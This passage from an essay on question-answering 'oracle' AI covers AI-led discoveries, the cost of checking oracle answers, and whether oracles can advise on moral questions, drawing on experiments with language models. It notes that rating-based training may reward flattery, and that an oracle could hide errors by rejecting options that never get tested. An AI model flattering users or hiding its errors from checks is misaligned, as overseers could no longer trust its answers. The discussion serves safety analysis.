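In biology, the answers are more clearly separate from the experiments. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced a discovery that Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes.

The scientists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic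 as stating that people did all the laboratory work.

The agents used tools to do a large part of the work of proposing a hypothesis. However, little in the task seems to require action in the outside world. A system with read-only access to the database could have returned the same 20 candidates as an answer.

Other biologists can quickly check whether the repeats are there. Finding out what the enzyme does will take longer, and Anthropic doesn't yet know. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary, and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic's report had not been peer reviewed.

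The originality of the finding is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his unpublished doctoral research reached "essentially the same finding" after four years of work. He had used Claude extensively in that research, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports him as saying that his team had been sharing its work with the model. The agents may have drawn on his work, or they may have found the same pattern independently by searching similar data. The answer alone can't show which happened, and the two would imply very different things about the system's ability.

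### AI research and beginners in a laboratory

Software can run most of the experiments in AI research, which may make it better suited to automation than other fields. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the papers they produced. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

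Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they were well informed but perhaps not neutral. Still, the agents could run the experiments but fell short on the judgments that make experiments worth running. No tool like Lean exists for checking whether a paper answers its question well, so experts in the subject had to judge the papers.

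Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a much more modest use of AI in a randomised trial with 153 people who had no laboratory training. Some could ask language models from mid-2025 questions, while the others had only the internet. The models answered questions and the beginners did the work by hand, which is close to what supporters of oracles have in mind. The core sequence of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with a language model and 6.6% of those without one.

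The trial found no sign that answers alone made beginners competent, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit. The two groups were about equal in size, so the percentages correspond to only four successes in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better, so using a model could nearly double the success rate. Newer models may give better help, and trained biologists might benefit more from the same answers because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad reply.

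### The price of a wrong answer

Astra solved only 2 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's main test but was still useful. The run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per verified solution, and no mathematician had to read the 66 failures. This fits Bostrom's view that even an oracle nobody trusts could be useful for mathematics.

Now suppose the drug company's oracle proposed new drugs with the same success rate, and the only check was a trial that cost two hundred million dollars and lasted eighteen months. The company would need 34 trials on average for each drug that worked:

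34 × $200 million = $6.8 billion

The trials would take 51 years if run one after another. Tests on cells would eliminate some bad proposals sooner, but the company would still need an oracle whose unchecked answers were right far more often. It could measure the oracle's accuracy on finished trials that the oracle had never seen, though the result would be a less reliable guide to its accuracy on a drug unlike any that people had tried before.

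Expensive checks also make one kind of mistake very hard to detect. A trial will expose the error if the oracle wrongly predicts that a drug will work, but if it wrongly predicts that a drug will fail, the company cancels the trial and never learns of the mistake. An oracle could therefore reject many good drugs and still have an excellent record on the trials that took place. The company could catch this by occasionally testing a drug that the oracle had rejected, but it would be tempted to skip these tests because each one costs two hundred million dollars.

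## Moral questions, 2004 to 2026

Supporters of oracles have hoped they could help with moral questions, even though moral answers can't be tested the way a drug trial can test a forecast. A superintelligence that acts on its own needs an aim, and the people who might build one disagree about what it should be. An oracle that reasoned better than any philosopher might settle or at least narrow some of these disagreements, while people could still reject its answers.

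How much an oracle could help with moral questions depends on what its users ask. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used this dilemma in an experiment in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. They note that most people oppose pushing him, although most would divert the trolley onto a side track where it would kill one person. A machine in charge of a country's hospitals would often have to choose between harming a few people and failing to save more.

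### Asking whether to push

The most direct question is "Is it right to push him?", which assumes that there is a correct answer and that a machine can find it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume moral expertise is possible and engineers can build it into machines. If there is no correct answer, an oracle restricted to "yes" and "no" will still give one, and the reader won't know that the question was faulty.

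A more modest question is "What follows from these premises?" If fewer deaths are always better, one should push the stranger. If one must never use a person merely as a means, one should not, though it is less clear what this principle implies about the side track. The oracle can answer without establishing which premise is true, and people can check its reasoning step by step. The answer may also expose a conflict in someone's beliefs. A person who thinks fewer deaths are always better but also thinks pushing is wrong has to give up one of these views or add another principle.

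The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser in 2018 that would tell users which action best fits their own principles. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar cite the proposal in *Beyond Verdicts* in support of the claim that such advice is valuable to people who have to act quickly. The adviser would be less helpful to the designers of a superintelligence, because they would still have to choose whose principles to enter.

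### What Fred would want

Instead of asking the oracle a moral question, people could ask what they would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superhuman AI should take its goal from the answer. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

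In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky wouldn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he were more like the person he wants to be. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. It is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, so far as their wishes agreed.

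In the bridge case, an oracle would have to predict what people would think of pushing the stranger after all this learning and reflection. They might not end up with one view. Yudkowsky uses "spread" when the result is unpredictable, for instance if people would come to favour pushing in 55% of the ways the debate could go. "Muddle" means self-contradiction, as when people would condemn whichever choice they made. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to people today.

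Yudkowsky wanted a new AI to leave a problem open, call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess, when what people would want was too unpredictable and contradictory. He also wanted it to require much more agreement before steering humanity towards a particular future than before preventing one.

Agreement here isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky writes that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He gives no formula, but suppose the system multiplied numbers by strength, and the minority felt seven times as strongly:

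majority = 60 × 1 = 60

minority = 10 × 7 = 70

The minority would win, but whether strong feelings should count for this much is itself a moral question, and so is what counts as reasoning better. Fred would know more than he does now after ten years of studying economics or ten years of nursing dying patients, but the two experiences might lead him to different views about the bridge. Yudkowsky answers that the extrapolation should work as people would wish it to, but the designers still have to choose an initial procedure.

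In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity: designers specify a way of finding the right values instead of writing the values down. Its main attraction is that the machine wouldn't be stuck with its designers' moral mistakes. In his post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky similarly says that the builders of a safe AI would not put their personal values into it directly.

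In a mailing-list reply in June 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI he was proposing would define itself as an approximation to humanity's volition, rather than consult that volition as data. This was not an oracle. If an oracle only reported its prediction, people could read it and refuse to act on it. That is a real safeguard when they would readily accept the answer once they heard the explanation. It is much weaker when they would need years of education to see why the answer was right, because they would have to reject a possibly good answer or take it on trust. Yudkowsky himself wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following someone's volition while that person protested.

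### No result to wait for

Training an oracle to answer moral questions is difficult because no later event shows whether its answers were right. In the trolley problem, for example, observers could count the deaths afterwards, but the count wouldn't show whether someone should have pushed a stranger onto the track to stop the trolley. The trainers therefore need a substitute for the correct answer.

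One substitute is an expert's opinion. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, such as a patient who refuses treatment, she rated how strongly four duties applied to each possible response and said which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that reproduced her judgments. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could predict one person's advice.

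Another substitute is the opinion of a crowd. Liwei Jiang and colleagues took this approach in 2021 with Delphi, a language model that learned to judge everyday situations from crowd workers' answers. Suppose 70% of raters think it is wrong to push the stranger, and a system earns a point whenever it agrees with a randomly chosen rater:

expected score for "wrong" = 0.7

expected score for "right" = 0.3

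If 70% of raters call an act wrong, the system will learn to answer "wrong" whether or not they are correct. In a society where most raters approved of slavery, the same training would have taught it to approve of slavery too. A proper scoring rule wouldn't solve this, because it would only make the system report honestly that 70% of raters object. If people instead rate complete answers, training may also reward flattery or an agreeable style.

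Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of moral competence in language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer. Twenty-eight checked whether models gave consistent verdicts, and only 10 considered whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. Nearly all the studies presented situations with the morally important details already picked out, and just three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

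The reviewers recommend judging the quality of a model's reasoning instead of looking for one correct verdict, because reasonable people often disagree. That seems right for an adviser who helps somebody think. But several answers may pass this test, and the designers of a superintelligence would still have to pick one.

Predicting people's present opinions is easier, and researchers can score the predictions. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports on a study that compared two older OpenAI models' predictions with 940 people's ratings of 60 situations. The predictions were highly correlated with the average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. Predictions can correlate with ratings without matching them. If people rate three acts 2, 4 and 6, and a model predicts 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect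 although every prediction is wrong.

Newer models may predict these ratings better. Extrapolated volition would require a forecast about wiser people who don't exist, so researchers couldn't collect their ratings to check the forecast.

### Someone said that torture is wrong

Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, tried to avoid building a moral theory into its data. If a document condemned torture, the system would record "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'". They point out that everyone can agree on whether A said this, including philosophers who think moral statements are neither true nor false. The system would treat "Red is the best color" the same way, because it looks like a factual claim but expresses a preference.

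They limit their argument for the system's accuracy to claims that are definitely true or false. For people who think moral claims are among these, they add that the system, like human scientists, is not guaranteed to reach the moral truth.

This is a sensible limit, but it leaves open what the system should say if somebody asks whether torture is wrong. When a drug makes patients faint, that fact helps to explain why doctors say so. But suppose people would condemn torture with a probability of 0.95 whether or not it was really wrong, because they would be horrified by the pain in either case. Starting from even odds, one condemnation gives

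1 × (0.95 / 0.95) = 1, or 50%

A million more condemnations of torture would leave the estimate at 50%. Someone who thinks moral reflection can discover moral truths, as mathematical reflection discovers mathematical ones, would expect fewer condemnations if torture were not wrong, and so would count them as evidence. The system's answer therefore depends on a philosophical assumption that it can't settle from records of what people said.

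Scientist AI could still help with the factual parts of a moral dispute, such as whether torture produces reliable information. Its guardrail doesn't need a moral theory, though people have to decide which harms it checks for.

### Acting on someone else's verdict

Even if an oracle's moral verdicts were correct, it might be a mistake to follow them without understanding them. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes deferring to an adviser, which means believing something because the adviser said it, from judging the adviser's reasons for oneself. Most people believe in exotic states of matter because physicists say they exist, and this seems fine. It seems stranger to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor says so.

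The philosopher Sarah McGrath has asked why deferring to others on moral questions should seem strange if there are moral facts that some people know better than others. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that deference limits moral growth and that people should develop their own understanding. Someone who knows only that the oracle said "don't push" can't tell whether to divert the trolley onto the side track, and can't explain the decision to the families of the five who died. Other writers care more about results and think people should defer to a morally better adviser if one exists.

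For a decision as important as what goal to give a superintelligence, getting the right answer probably matters more than the moral growth of whoever asked. But people who don't understand an answer will struggle to notice if it is wrong. An engineer can rely on a forecasting program she doesn't understand if it has accurately predicted the results of past trials. A moral oracle can't build such a record, so people can judge its answers only by the reasons it gives.

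### Advice that people like

Several experiments have tested whether people value moral advice from language models. Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and considered GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, though not significantly more nuanced. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told *Scientific American* that such findings should be treated with some skepticism.

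GPT-4o may have learned from some of the columns in the test. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model, so that differences in style would matter less. Readers who didn't know the source preferred GPT-4's advice in 57% of choices. A panel of academics and clergy preferred it in 55.5%, but only 11 of them made these choices, so the result is compatible with no preference.

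In a further experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6% of those who had seen no advice preferred a human adviser. Among those who read both a human's reply and an AI's, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. Much of the resistance to AI advice therefore seems to be to the idea of it, and is weaker among people who have read some.

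Readers can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above people's without knowing the source of either. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to the model's style. The human answers came from university undergraduates, so GPT-4 may simply have written better prose.

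### Contradictory advice

Krügel and colleagues tested the consistency of ChatGPT's moral advice as well as its influence. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they asked it in several wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of six of these answers, along with either the bridge or the side-track dilemma.

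The participants' verdicts tended to follow the advice they read. In the bridge dilemma, the majority verdict changed with the advice. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80% said they would have reached the same verdict without advice, but the verdicts they imagined reaching also varied with the advice, so many of them must have been mistaken.

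The researchers analysed only 767 of their 1,851 recruits because they excluded anyone who couldn't identify both the adviser and the advice. They had announced this rule in advance, but the result may not apply to less attentive readers. They also didn't test a group that received no advice, so they couldn't tell which of the two positions had influenced people more.

A chatbot that gives contradictory answers to a moral question must sometimes be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. If it recommends the sacrifice 60% of the time and opposes it 40%, it can be right at most 60% of the time. A chatbot that always recommends pushing the stranger is consistent but could always be wrong. Its advice could also change when its developer replaces it with a new version. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian,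 meaning more concerned with total consequences, from one version to the next.

Landes and colleagues used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote advice for and against keeping the promise. On a 100-point scale, 189 participants' answers to six such dilemmas were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. It made no significant difference whether they thought the adviser was ChatGPT or a man with a doctorate in philosophy.

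Next, 490 people tried a chatbot that the researchers had made either helpful or useless. When one person asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance. Participants rated this version much lower, but its later advice on a moral dilemma influenced people as much as the helpful version's advice did. In a third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

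Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each reply that seems good enough and give little weight to the adviser's record. This protects them from ridiculous advice but not from plausible mistakes, the kind a capable oracle would make.

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Later models may contradict themselves less and persuade people more, but neither change would show that their moral advice is right.

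### Powerful ideologies

*Thinking inside the box* advises against asking an oracle questions that challenge powerful ideologies. If an oracle said that a major religion or political movement was morally mistaken, the oracle's owners couldn't prove this to the followers, who would have reason to call the answer rigged and try to shut the oracle down. A rival movement that liked the answer might try to take control of the oracle.

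This advice rules out much of what people hoped a moral oracle would do, because nearly every ideology has a stake in what a superintelligence should aim at. People could still ask smaller questions, such as what each group's principles imply about a particular case, or which factual beliefs a dispute depends on. They could also ask for a compromise that several groups would accept, then test the answer by proposing it to those groups.
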